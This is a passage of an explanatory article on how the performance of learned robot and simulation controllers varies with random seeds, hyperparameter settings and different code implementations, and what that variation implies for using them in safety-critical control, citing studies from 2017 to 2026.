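# Robustness of learned controllers to seeds, hyperparameters and implementations before safety-critical use

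## The claim and the terms it uses

A learned controller is a control program that a computer works out from recorded examples or trial and error, instead of an engineer deriving it from a model of the machine. Researchers train such controllers for legged robots, drones and robot arms. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the number that starts the random number generator, and a slightly different choice can turn a controller that works into one that fails. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) concluded that algorithms with such fragilities "cannot be integrated into mission critical control systems without significant simplification ...". The same sentence appears in their version for that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement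 learning*.

Mania and colleagues criticized model-free reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a computer improves a controller by trying it out and scoring the result, without a mathematical model of the machine. By 2018 such methods had surpassed human players at Go and at video games, but Mania and colleagues knew of no successful use on physical systems outside research demonstrations. They blamed the amount of data the methods need and the difficulty of choosing among so many methods and implementing them. They also thought that researchers were making the methods more complicated so that they would need less data, which made the other two problems worse and had led to a "reproducibility crisis". As evidence, the paper cites two studies that found that results changed with settings, seeds and code.

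Mania and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest method that could pass the field's standard tests, in which simulated bodies learn to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their method, Augmented Random Search, uses a single matrix, not a neural network, to turn the body's measured positions and speeds into motor commands. In each round, the program draws a set of random changes to the matrix, tries each change and its opposite, and shifts the matrix towards whatever scored better, with a step size that depends on how widely the scores spread. On three random seeds, a common number at the time, this matched or beat the data efficiency that other papers had reported for much more elaborate methods.

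Mania and colleagues then ran the search on a hundred seeds. They report that it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on five of the six tasks and only 20 per cent of the time on the sixth, a two-legged walker. Some of the simulated humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. "Simplification" and "robustification" are therefore separate demands, because the method was about as simple as a learning method can be and its results still depended heavily on the seed. NIPS (2018) published three reviews with the paper. One reviewer called the hundred-seed evaluation the largest they had seen on these tasks. Another objected that Mania and colleagues had adapted the method to each problem, which weakens any comparison with general-purpose algorithms.

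### A pendulum and its controller

A pendulum that hangs from a motorised pivot can illustrate the terms used here. The task is to swing the pendulum up and balance it upside down. *dm_control* (2020), which documents a collection of simulated control tasks, specifies a version in which the motor has one sixth of the strength needed to lift the weight from a motionless horizontal position. The controller therefore has to swing the weight back and forth several times before it reaches the top.

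A controller works in a loop. At each time step it receives a measurement of the pendulum, the observation, and puts out an action, in this case how hard the motor turns and in which direction. The pendulum's state, meaning its angle and its speed of rotation, then changes. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, writes the change as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t)),

where x is the state, u the action, e a random disturbance such as a draught or a knock, and f the physics that combines them. Because the controller sees the new state before it chooses the next action, it can correct for disturbances as they arrive. Engineers call this feedback. The function from observations to actions is the policy. It can be a matrix, as in Augmented Random Search, but it is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters.

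Reinforcement learning needs a score, and the pendulum task gives a reward of 1 for each step when the pole is within 30 degrees of upright and 0 for every other step. An episode is one attempt of 1,000 steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. A policy that takes 150 steps to get the pole up and then keeps it there has a return of 850, while one that only rocks the weight near the bottom gets 0, however close it is to succeeding.

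Reinforcement learning runs policies, records the rewards and adjusts the policies' parameters to raise the average return. Much of the research on continuous control, where actions are continuous quantities such as torque, uses either Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Behaviour cloning uses no reward. For example, an expert swings a pendulum up many times, and supervised learning then fits a policy that reproduces the expert's recorded action for each observation.

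A training method consists of an algorithm, its code, its settings and the procedure for tuning those settings. A training run is one complete execution of the method, and it produces a policy. A frozen policy is one that engineers deploy after they stop changing its parameters.

A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial parameters, the motor's exploratory pushes and the pendulum's starting positions. Mania and colleagues derived the seeds for all their parallel programs and simulators from a single integer. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training begins. Augmented Random Search has three or four, including the step size and the scale of the random changes. Methods that use neural networks usually have more, because the network's size and shape are also hyperparameters.

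An implementation is a particular piece of code for a named algorithm. Two laboratories can both report results for PPO even if only one of them rescales the observations before they reach the network. Such details can determine whether training succeeds. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the simulated humanoid until they rescaled the measurements of its state, although their method did not need this step for the other five bodies.

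Run-to-run variation is the spread in results when a controller is trained repeatedly with only the seed changed. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained a pendulum controller this way a hundred times, using PPO on the swing-up task, and 30 per cent of the runs failed, with returns around zero. Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much performance changes when settings move away from their tuned values or are reused on another task.

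Controllers learned from demonstrations can still depend on the seed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several ways of training a low-cost robot arm from examples. One method, Diffusion Policy, trained on 100 demonstrations, scored 6 out of 10 with one seed and 0 out of 10 with another, and the second policy scored 0 again on a re-test. Two seeds are too few to say how large the effect is. For ACT, another method in the comparison, the differences between four seeds were no larger than chance could explain at any given number of demonstrations.

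### Two meanings of "robust"

Control engineers used the word "robust" before it came to describe learning algorithms. They call a controller robust if it keeps working when the machine or its surroundings differ from what the designer assumed, for example, when the weight is heavier, the motor is weaker, or somebody pushes the pole. Recht uses the word this way for controllers that tolerate errors in the estimated model of a machine. So does *dm_control*, which describes randomly varying the simulator's physical properties during training as a popular way to make learned policies more robust. In the 2018 sentence, Mania and colleagues instead complain that a training method gives good policies only for some seeds, settings and versions of the code.

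Let θ = A(s, h, c) be the policy parameters that algorithm A produces in a training run with seed s, hyperparameters h and code c. Let J(θ, d) be the return that this policy earns under operating conditions d, which include wear, noise and knocks.

- A policy is robust if J(θ, d) stays high while d varies and θ stays fixed.
- A training method is robust if J(A(s, h, c), d) stays high under ordinary conditions d while s varies freely and h and c vary a little.

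Neither kind of robustness implies the other. In the pendulum example, an engineer might take one of the successful PPO policies, make the weight a tenth heavier, knock the pole at random moments, and find that the pole returns to upright every time. That policy is robust, even though the method that produced it still fails in three runs out of ten. A different method might be robust, with a return near 850 for every seed and every sensible setting, yet produce no robust policies because they all time their swings to the exact strength of the simulated motor. On a real motor with 5 per cent less torque, every one of them would stop short of the top.

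*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate metrics for variation between training runs and variation in a trained policy's performance. For the first group, the user chooses whether the seed, the hyperparameters or the implementation may differ between runs, to find out how much each contributes to the variation. The second group compares a fixed policy's scores over repeated episodes after training. This is narrower than what a control engineer would ask of the policy, because repeated episodes in one simulator contain only the randomness that its designers put in. A policy with perfectly steady scores in simulation might still fail on the weaker motor.

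The two properties are distinct, but work on one can improve the other. An experiment in Recht's survey illustrates this. It uses an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooling device. The task is an instance of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, in this case on temperature and cooling effort. Without cooling, temperature deviations eventually grow by about 2.4 per cent per step. Each source's own deviation grows by 1 per cent per step, and heat from its neighbours adds the rest. A controller that prevents this growth by bringing the state back towards its target is called a stabilising controller.

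Recht counted how often each learning method returned a stabilising controller, which measures the method rather than any single policy. Methods that estimated the dynamics and then trusted the estimate often returned controllers that failed to stabilise the system. For example, if a heat source's own growth factor is 1.01 but the estimate is 0.99, the source appears to cool by itself, so the resulting controller does too little to cool it. When Recht instead required each controller to be robust in the old engineering sense, by tolerating the likely error in the estimate, the training method also became more robust and found stabilising controllers much more dependably.

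### The argument in steps

Mania and colleagues did not explain how they reasoned from the algorithms' fragility to a verdict on their use, nor did they define "mission critical". Safety-critical control, in which a failure can injure or kill, is the most important case. Recht had it in mind when he wrote that reinforcement learning must become safe and reliable before it can expand into technologies such as self-driving vehicles. The argument for this case can run as follows.

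1. The quality of the policy that comes out of a training run varies widely with arbitrary choices: the seed, small changes to the hyperparameters, details of the implementation.
2. This variation leaves engineers with poor knowledge of how safely the particular policy they deploy will behave.
3. Safety-critical use requires good knowledge of how safely the deployed policy will behave.
4. Therefore engineers must make the training method robust before they use its policies in safety-critical control.

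The claim that outcomes vary with arbitrary choices is empirical. Anyone with enough computing time can test it by repeating the training runs and measuring the spread in results. The spread may differ between algorithms and tasks, or between the methods of 2018 and those of today.

The claim that this variation leaves the deployed policy's safety poorly known concerns what an engineer can infer about that policy from the results of other training runs. Two people can agree that 30 per cent of the pendulum runs fail and still disagree about what those failures imply about a policy from a run that succeeded. Critics of the argument reply that only one policy is ever deployed. The claim matters most where training ends before the machine goes into service. A failed run in a simulator then harms nobody, so any threat to safety has to come from what the engineers do not know about the frozen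 policy they chose. Tanaka and Mahmood study controllers that learn while they operate, where a failing run can cause harm directly.

The requirement of good knowledge also concerns evidence, but it is a standard, not a factual claim. How much knowledge is enough depends on how serious a failure would be and on who has the authority to accept the risk. Experiments can show whether a given policy meets the standard, but no experiment on pendulums can set it.

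The three premises imply only that engineers need better knowledge of the deployed policy than a fragile training method gives them. The conclusion that they must repair the method also requires assuming that nothing else can supply that knowledge or make up for its absence. Someone who accepts all three premises might leave the method fragile and instead test the frozen policy exhaustively, or pair it with a backup controller, which is a simpler, verified controller that takes over when a monitor finds the policy's action or the system's state unsafe.

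## How much results change with the random seed

Of the arbitrary choices that may affect a policy's quality, the random seed is the easiest to test, because a researcher can change it without changing anything else. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and task, for a total of 11,800 runs. The tasks range from a pendulum with one motor to a humanoid whose policy sets 56 motor commands at every step. Each PPO run lasted 10 million time steps and each SAC run 1 million, and each algorithm's settings were the same on every task.

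They scored each run by its average return over all its episodes, including the early ones, so a run that learns slowly scores below a fast one even if both end with equally good policies. Only the end of training matters for a frozen policy, which makes the scores from the last 100,000 steps more informative. On the 21 tasks where every algorithm in their comparison made some progress, the 95th-percentile PPO run beat the 5th-percentile PPO run by an average of 29 per cent of the possible score over the whole of training, and by 33 per cent over the last 100,000 steps. For SAC the gaps were 20 and 25 per cent. Even the late scores only approximate how well a frozen policy would do, because the policy keeps exploring and changing until the last step.

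### The shape of the spread

An engineer cannot tell from an average gap what a bad run looks like. Tanaka and Mahmood plotted the 100 scores for each combination and found that some distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some had one peak and a long tail, and others had two peaks. PPO's scores on the pendulum had two peaks, one around zero for the 30 per cent of runs that failed and another far higher for the successful runs. If the failed runs had all scored zero and the successful runs 850, the average would be 595, a score that no run obtained. On a task in which a two-legged walker has to stand upright, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to about 900.

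To see how common such shapes are, they applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a normal distribution. Only about 32 per cent of the results showed no significant departure from normality. With 100 runs the test can detect departures too small to matter, so the other 68 per cent do not all involve occasional disastrous runs. But an engineer who knows only the mean and standard deviation of such a method's results cannot estimate how often it fails by assuming a normal distribution.

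The two-peaked shape is the most troublesome for safety, because a small experiment can miss the lower peak. If 30 per cent of runs fail, a researcher who tries three seeds on the pendulum has about a one in three chance of seeing only good controllers (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

A narrow spread can also mean that the runs all failed. On 26 of the 48 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the pendulum, even the 95th-percentile PPO run averaged less than 200 points out of 1,000. The same was true of SAC on 24 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left these tasks out of the averages above because runs that all fail have similar scores, so the spread alone would make the results look reassuringly consistent.

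For comparison, they also trained three image-recognition systems 100 times each by supervised learning. One system read handwritten digits, one classified small photographs and one located objects in pictures. The accuracy curves of the repeated runs were nearly identical, no run collapsed, and the widest gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles was 5 per cent. The classifier of small photographs varied more in its loss, the error measure that training reduces, but still much less than the controllers did. Seed sensitivity as large as in the pendulum result is therefore not a general property of neural networks.

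However, the image systems differed from the controllers in two ways. They learned from labelled examples instead of rewards, and they faced an easier kind of test because a mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next, whereas a controller's mistake changes the state it has to deal with next. Controllers that learn from recorded examples differ from the image systems in the second way but not the first, and driving experiments with such controllers, described below, found large differences between seeds.

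### Earlier experiments

The two studies that Mania and colleagues cited in 2018 had looked for the same effect with far fewer runs. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tuned the settings of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, then trained it ten times on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They divided the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves differed significantly in a t-test averaged over the whole of training (t = -9.09, p = 0.0016). On Hopper, a one-legged body, the same procedure gave no significant difference (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

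Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the Half-Cheetah result widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. Three researchers worked on both papers, and the t and p values agree to the fourth decimal place, so the papers almost certainly report the same experiment rather than an original and a replication. Henderson and colleagues concluded that changing the seed is enough to create statistically different distributions.

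Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong. Both groups came from the same method with the same settings, so the true difference between them was zero and the small p-value was a false alarm. A random split should rarely produce a p-value that small. The experiment is better evidence that comparisons between algorithms can mislead. If one group of five had been labeled "new method" and the other "baseline", a reader would have seen a large and apparently significant improvement where there was none. Islam and colleagues knew that researchers could exploit this and pointed out that several published codebases included a routine that searched for the best seed.

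In Henderson and colleagues' results, the spread depends on the algorithm as well as the task. On Hopper, TRPO had an average return of 2,965, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2,854 to 3,076. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an older relative of SAC, averaged 1,632 on the same task, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. They normally used five runs per result, so the wider interval reflects more variation between runs.

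Five or ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. Mania and colleagues could do a hundred per task because their random search needed little computation, and their results show that three seeds can give a very misleading picture. They had chosen the settings for each task using three fixed seeds. With the best settings, the two-legged walker reached its target score on those seeds after an average of 24,000 episodes. When they kept the settings and drew 100 new seeds, it reached the target on only 20 per cent of them. At that rate, three new seeds would all succeed less than once in a hundred attempts. The good result on the first three was probably due in part to choosing settings that happened to suit those seeds.

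Some bad seeds only slowed learning, and those runs would eventually have found a policy with a high return. Others led to a poor way of moving that no small adjustment could improve. On a machine with 48 processors, a quarter of the seeds trained the simulated humanoid to a return of 6,000 within 13 minutes, while half needed more than 21 minutes. The slower seeds produced the humanoids that hopped or walked backward, as well as some that moved in a swirling motion.

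These gaits also show that a return can be a poor guide to behaviour. The standard humanoid task awards 5 points for every step without a fall, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Mania and colleagues set their threshold at 6,000 because they did not think lower scores were meaningful evidence of walking.

### Safety costs as well as returns

A high return may conceal how often a controller breaks a safety limit. Research on safe reinforcement learning therefore often assigns each time step a cost as well as a reward, and trains the controller to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven such algorithms, along with ordinary PPO, on eight simulated tasks. In one task, a sphere has to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. In others, a humanoid has to run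 without exceeding a speed limit, or a six-legged spider has to walk with certain feet off the ground. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode over 128 test episodes is below 25.

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of the seed by training every algorithm with 20 seeds at the easiest difficulty level and calculating confidence intervals for the final scores. With ten seeds, the 95 per cent interval was about ±5 per cent of the average when the sphere navigated to goals or travelled in a circle. It was about ±30 per cent when the sphere had to push a block, the spider walked on restricted feet, or a two-legged walker followed a path strewn with hazards. By the usual formulas, an interval of ±30 per cent from ten runs implies a standard deviation of 40 to 50 per cent of the average, compared with 7 or 8 per cent for the goal and circle tasks.

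Even with twenty seeds, the hardest tasks had intervals of about 30 per cent. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to runs that occasionally fail to learn anything useful, the same pattern seen with the pendulum. Each of their runs lasted 500 million steps, fifty times as long as the PPO runs of Tanaka and Mahmood. The tasks differ, so the two spreads are not directly comparable, but the result is evidence against the idea that plentiful simulated experience alone will remove the variation. Intervals were wider still for policies that learned from camera images instead of direct sensor readings.

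The intervals from the 20-seed experiment combine reward with cost and average over all eight algorithms, so they cannot show whether the seed affects safety more or less than it affects performance. The main safety results have a related weakness, because Tomilin and colleagues rate each algorithm safe or unsafe on each task for all its training runs together. PPO Lagrangian, a variant of PPO that raises the penalty on costs for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, was safe on all eight tasks at the two harder levels, although its rewards were low. Ordinary PPO was not safe on any task at the hardest level.

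Average results across seeds are useful for ranking algorithms, but a machine uses the policy from a single training run. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, and nine of ten policies have a cost of 15 while the tenth has a cost of 100. The average is 23.5, so the algorithm passes, but an engineer who happens to deploy the tenth policy has a controller whose cost is four times the limit. The share of seeds that end above the limit would be more useful to that engineer than the average cost.

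Violations during training matter only if training takes place on the real machine. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four algorithms throughout training on the humanoid with a speed limit. All four ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it along the way. The worst, P3O, exceeded the permitted cost by more than 100% on average over the course of training. These are averages over ten seeds, so individual runs may have been much worse.

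### Controllers trained from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, like the training of the image systems, and every run can use the same recorded data, so one might expect the resulting controllers to be almost interchangeable.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained one driving model 12 times with different seeds and measured how often each copy completed its drives in a simulated town. The seed determined only the network's initial weights and the order in which it saw the training data. They then repeated the experiment with a network that took part of its initial weights from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They report the variation in success rate as follows.

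| Traffic in the test | Random initial weights | Some weights from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

Codevilla and colleagues call these figures variances, but explain the largest as the amount by which the success rate can change. On that reading, the same model trained on the same data could drive well in dense traffic with one seed and badly with another. Using common starting weights removed most of the variation on empty roads but very little in dense traffic, where a bad policy has the most chances to cause a collision. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, particularly of a difference as small as that between 42 and 38 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues nevertheless included training instability among the problems that need more research before behaviour cloning can be used on real roads.

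The driving results suggest that the image systems were consistent more because of how researchers tested them than because they used supervised learning. A driving policy can imitate the recorded actions well on average and still crash if it makes its few errors in dangerous situations. Other driving researchers have treated the seed as a threat to their comparisons. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) examines seed dependence and other non-determinism in driving models to establish when a reported improvement is meaningful.

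Newer evidence from robot arms is more mixed. In the 2026 comparison on a low-cost arm, the two seeds of Diffusion Policy gave very different scores, while chance could account for the differences between seeds of ACT. A policy that succeeds half the time will score anywhere from 3 to 7 in about nine out of ten tests of ten attempts each, so two equally good policies can get quite different scores when there are few attempts. Scores also depend on luck in the test itself, such as where an object lies. To attribute a difference to the training seed, researchers have to test each policy often enough to average out that luck, which is expensive on a physical robot.

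### Where the spread is small

Some reinforcement learning results vary much less with the seed. TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and plans with it, had a gap of about 12 per cent on the 21 tasks where Tanaka and Mahmood measured a gap of 29 per cent for PPO. Even so, TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run stayed below 200 points on 17 of the 48 tasks in the full suite. In the experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, the sphere reached its goals with similar scores for nearly every seed. Mania and colleagues found that random search was least sensitive to the seed on Half-Cheetah.

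In the successful cases, almost every run finds a workable solution. The number of motors does not predict this well, because the pendulum has only one and 30 per cent of PPO runs still fail on it. The way each task gives reward may explain more of the difference. The pendulum task gives none until the pole is nearly upright, so a run that never swings it that high has nothing to learn from. Half-Cheetah rewards any forward movement, and an episode does not end if the body tips over.

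Results can vary widely with the seed even on an easy task. On Half-Cheetah, the ten TRPO runs of Islam and colleagues separated into two very different groups. A small spread therefore applies only to the algorithm and task on which it was measured, and engineers who change either one have to measure it again. Mania and colleagues noted that SAC's developers had tested its sensitivity to the seed only on Half-Cheetah, the task on which Mania and colleagues' own method varied least.

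## How much results change with hyperparameters and code

Two competent engineers will often choose different hyperparameters and write different code. These choices take judgement, unlike the choice of a seed, where nobody expects one integer to work better than another.

The largest measurement of how hyperparameters affect results comes from offline learning, in which an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recordings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from simulated physical tasks, such as running, balancing a pole or opening a door with a robotic hand. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they trained about 200 policies, each with different hyperparameters.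 The algorithms include behaviour cloning, ACT and Diffusion Policy, as well as several that also use recorded rewards.

Each policy then attempted its task 100 times. Omi and colleagues rescaled the average return so that 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the score of the person, hand-written program or earlier learned policy that produced the recordings.

Tuning changed which algorithm looked better. Omi and colleagues trained five of the algorithms using the original code and the developers' recommended settings, or the closest available, and compared the results with their own tuned policies on 49 of the physical datasets. With the original settings, Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, scored higher than Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which estimates how good the recorded actions were and favours the better ones. After tuning,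 IQL scored higher. Behaviour cloning, which often ranks near the bottom elsewhere, ranked near the middle.

The hyperparameters may not explain the whole reversal between BCQ and IQL, because the tuned policies also came from different code.

### Settings compared with seeds

Omi and colleagues also compared how much results varied across settings and across seeds. Results varied more across settings in 92 per cent of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83 per cent with outlying configurations removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, results varied about as much across seeds as across settings.

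The study's design tends to increase the measured effect of hyperparameters relative to that of seeds. The search covered wide ranges, with learning rates that could differ by a factor of 1,000, and narrower ranges would have given a smaller spread. Each configuration also produced only one policy, so the spread between configurations includes some variation due to seeds. To measure the seed's effect separately, Omi and colleagues trained one high-scoring configuration from each search with five seeds. Poor configurations may vary more across seeds than good ones, and this measurement would not detect that.

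Even so, a team can remove most of the large spread by tuning on its own task until its settings are in the best quarter. The seed then matters about as much as the remaining choice of settings. A team that copies its settings from another project is still exposed to the large spread. On the physical tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 configurations. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a team may have a good policy well before it knows whether it picked the best algorithm.

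Omi and colleagues tested how well settings carry over to a new task by training six of the algorithms on 25 environments, with settings chosen in three ways. The defaults of a popular software library gave a typical score of 0.47. Better defaults, taken from the middle of the values that had worked well in other environments, gave 0.70. Tuning on the target task gave 0.93. The better defaults therefore achieved about half of the improvement that tuning did, and the rest required settings specific to the task.

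Recovering that other half requires running many policies on the target task, including bad ones. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. On a real machine, each configuration tested produces a controller that might fail, so teams usually tune in simulation and hope that the best settings there also suit the machine.

### The settings that matter most

Omi and colleagues ranked the policies for each task by the value of one setting, ranked them again by score, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed to see which settings affected the results most. Usually one to three settings accounted for most of the effect. VQ-BeT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, has twelve tuned settings. The three most influential typically made up 74.5 per cent of the total effect, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all twelve mattered equally.

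On the Atari games, the learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm. On the physical tasks, the most influential setting depended on the algorithm. It was the learning rate for ACT and VQ-BeT, and the discount factor, which determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one, for BCQ. For Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, it was the width of the network. For Diffusion Policy, it was the number of steps the method takes to refine random noise into an action. Tuning only the learning rate would therefore miss the main source of variation in the last three methods on the physical tasks.

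The most influential setting also changed from task to task within one algorithm. For ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the action horizon mattered more on five datasets (a kitchen, a maze, a door and two versions of a running humanoid). The action horizon is the number of predicted actions the robot carries out before it takes a new observation, and the search allowed either one or four. For VQ-BeT, the action horizon mattered most on three datasets in which a cart balances one or two poles. This may be because an unstable pole leaves little time to act without new feedback, but a correlation between rankings cannot confirm that.

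Ranking can also miss settings that matter. If a setting works best in the middle of its range and badly at both ends, the two rankings may show almost no agreement, and the setting will appear unimportant. The method considers one setting at a time, so it cannot detect a learning rate that works well with a small network but very badly with a large one. Omi and colleagues' lists are therefore better evidence that a setting matters than that it doesn't.

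### How wide the good region is

A tuned score does not measure how hard it was to find good settings. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured this difficulty directly for offline goal-conditioned learning, in which a policy learns from unlabelled recordings to reach whatever goal it is given. They compared four algorithms (CRL, QRL, GCIQL and GCIVL) that differ in how they estimate whether an action brings the goal closer. All four used the same procedure to turn those estimates into a policy.

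For each algorithm and task, they tried 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature, with five seeds each. The temperature controls how strongly the policy favours recorded actions that looked better than average. The table shows the share of combinations that reached at least 90 per cent of the algorithm's best success rate, with that best rate in brackets.

| Task | CRL | QRL | GCIQL | GCIVL |
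|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 66% (83%) | 59% (84%) | 3% (70%) | 3% (74%) |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 17% (54%) | 23% (55%) | 14% (24%) | 2% (17%) |
| Arm moves a cube | 8% (28%) | 2% (18%) | 28% (77%) | 56% (91%) |
| Arm handles several objects | 3% (19%) | 8% (22%) | 47% (87%) | 41% (73%) |

In the medium maze, the best success rates of QRL and GCIVL were only ten points apart. But an engineer using GCIVL there would have to find one of only two good hyperparameter combinations out of 64 (3 per cent), while more than half of the combinations work well for QRL. On the cube task, GCIVL has by far the wider range of good settings. The width of that range therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task, as run-to-run variation does.

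The share of settings that come close to the best result is measured against each algorithm's own best, so it can be high even when that best is poor. In the large maze, 14 per cent of GCIQL's settings came close to its best result, but its best policy failed three times out of four.

The seed had a much smaller effect than the settings. The variance in success rate between seeds averaged 0.001 to 0.006, or a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. For comparison, GCIQL's success rate in the medium maze averaged 34 per cent over all settings and reached 70 per cent with the best.

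Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases, and every run started each new phase from the same partly trained network. In the last phase, the seeds changed the order of the data and the choice of practice goals but not the initial weights. In driving experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, shared starting weights removed most of the variation on empty roads, so they could also hide a good deal of seed sensitivity in the Töpperwien study.

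The restarts also limited the harm from bad settings, which could affect training for only one phase before the next restart. When Töpperwien and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without restarts, QRL still performed well over a wider range of settings than GCIQL in the medium maze.

The best hyperparameter settings also changed during training. On average, only about one to three of the seven best combinations at the end of one phase were still among the seven best at the end of the next. The settings an engineer picks after a short trial run may therefore be wrong for a full run.

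### Network size and reward scale

Researchers knew by 2018 that a single setting could ruin a result. Henderson and colleagues had trained PPO on Hopper with networks of different shapes. The average return was 2,790 with two hidden layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units, a common choice for DDPG. Hopper gives about one point for each step the body stays up, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a return of 61 means that the body falls over almost at once.

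The larger network has more than enough parameters to represent a hopping policy, so this failure came from training rather than a lack of capacity. Henderson and colleagues changed only the network, and a different learning rate might have made the larger one work. Their result shows that an engineer who changes the network's size cannot expect the rest of the training method to keep working.

Henderson and colleagues also tested the scale of the reward by multiplying each reward by a constant before DDPG learned from it. This does not alter the task, because a policy that collects more reward than another still does so when every reward is divided by ten. But DDPG trains a network to predict future rewards, and the constant changes the size of the predictions the network has to make and of the corrections it receives. They found that the constant could have a large effect on the final return,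 and that the effect was inconsistent across tasks and values of the constant.

The reward scale is in effect a choice of units, so it should not determine whether training works. Yet some of these training methods worked at one reward scale and failed at another.

### Different code for the same algorithm

Two teams with identical settings may still use different code. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 research papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent, then tested whether such implementations are equivalent. They used differential testing, a software engineering technique that gives the same input to several programs meant to do the same job and compares their outputs. Here the input was a set of hyperparameters, and the output was the trained policy's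 performance.

One study compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with five training runs per implementation on each game. One implementation was the original code from OpenAI's Baselines library. The others came from Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou, which are all popular and still maintained. Half of the training runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL produced a policy that beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of those with RLlib and Tianshou.

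The three better implementations were about equal on average but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about three such differences, so some of the nine may not be real. Others are too large to be due to chance. On Chopper Command, the average score was 5,519 with Stable Baselines3, 6,057 with CleanRL and 841 with Baselines.

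Hundal and colleagues then searched the code for causes. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used a newer version of the game library, which ends an episode after 108,000 frames, while Baselines used the older version, which allows longer episodes. When they set the same limit in all three, the significant differences disappeared on three of the nine games. On Double Dunk, the average score with Baselines rose from -13.4 to -3.0, in line with the other two. The programs also limited and averaged the updates to the network differently, but the discrepancies remained after they switched those features off.

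After receiving reports, the Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL teams identified two further differences that might explain the remaining six games, one in how timeouts are treated and the other in a limit on updates to the value estimates. Timeouts also matter in physical control. If a pendulum is still upright when an episode ends at step 1,000, the controller has not failed, but code that treats the time limit as a true ending trains the network as if no reward would have followed.

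Few of the discrepancies were confirmed as bugs. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading example in the documentation, which Hundal and colleagues had followed. RLlib's poor PPO results remained unexplained, although its developers confirmed a separate inconsistency in their version of SAC. Engineers are perhaps most likely to encounter a problem like the misleading example, because they often start from an example and have no reason to suspect it if training appears to run normally.

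In a test closer to physical control than Atari games, Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments that Islam and colleagues had run to find the best settings for DDPG on Half-Cheetah. Hundal and colleagues kept the settings but used the DDPG code in Stable Baselines3. Islam and colleagues had found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat two smaller ones, but with the new code a network with two layers of 100 units did just as well. They had also found that leaving rewards unscaled was best, but the scale made no clear difference with the new code. Only their advice to use the largest of three batch sizes still held.

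Something other than the code may have caused one or both reversals. Each setting had only five new training runs, few enough for the seed alone to produce a large difference on Half-Cheetah. The two groups of researchers also analysed their results differently. Whatever the cause, an engineer who followed the published advice with another library would have gained nothing from two of the three recommendations.

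### What made PPO better than TRPO

An earlier study, *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), showed that unreported code can matter more than the algorithm in a paper's title. PPO replaced TRPO as the standard method partly because it scored higher, which its inventors attributed to a new way of preventing the policy from changing too much in one update. Engstrom and colleagues noticed that the standard PPO code also contained several small additions, such as rescaling rewards and observations, reducing the learning rate during training, and setting the initial weights in a particular way.

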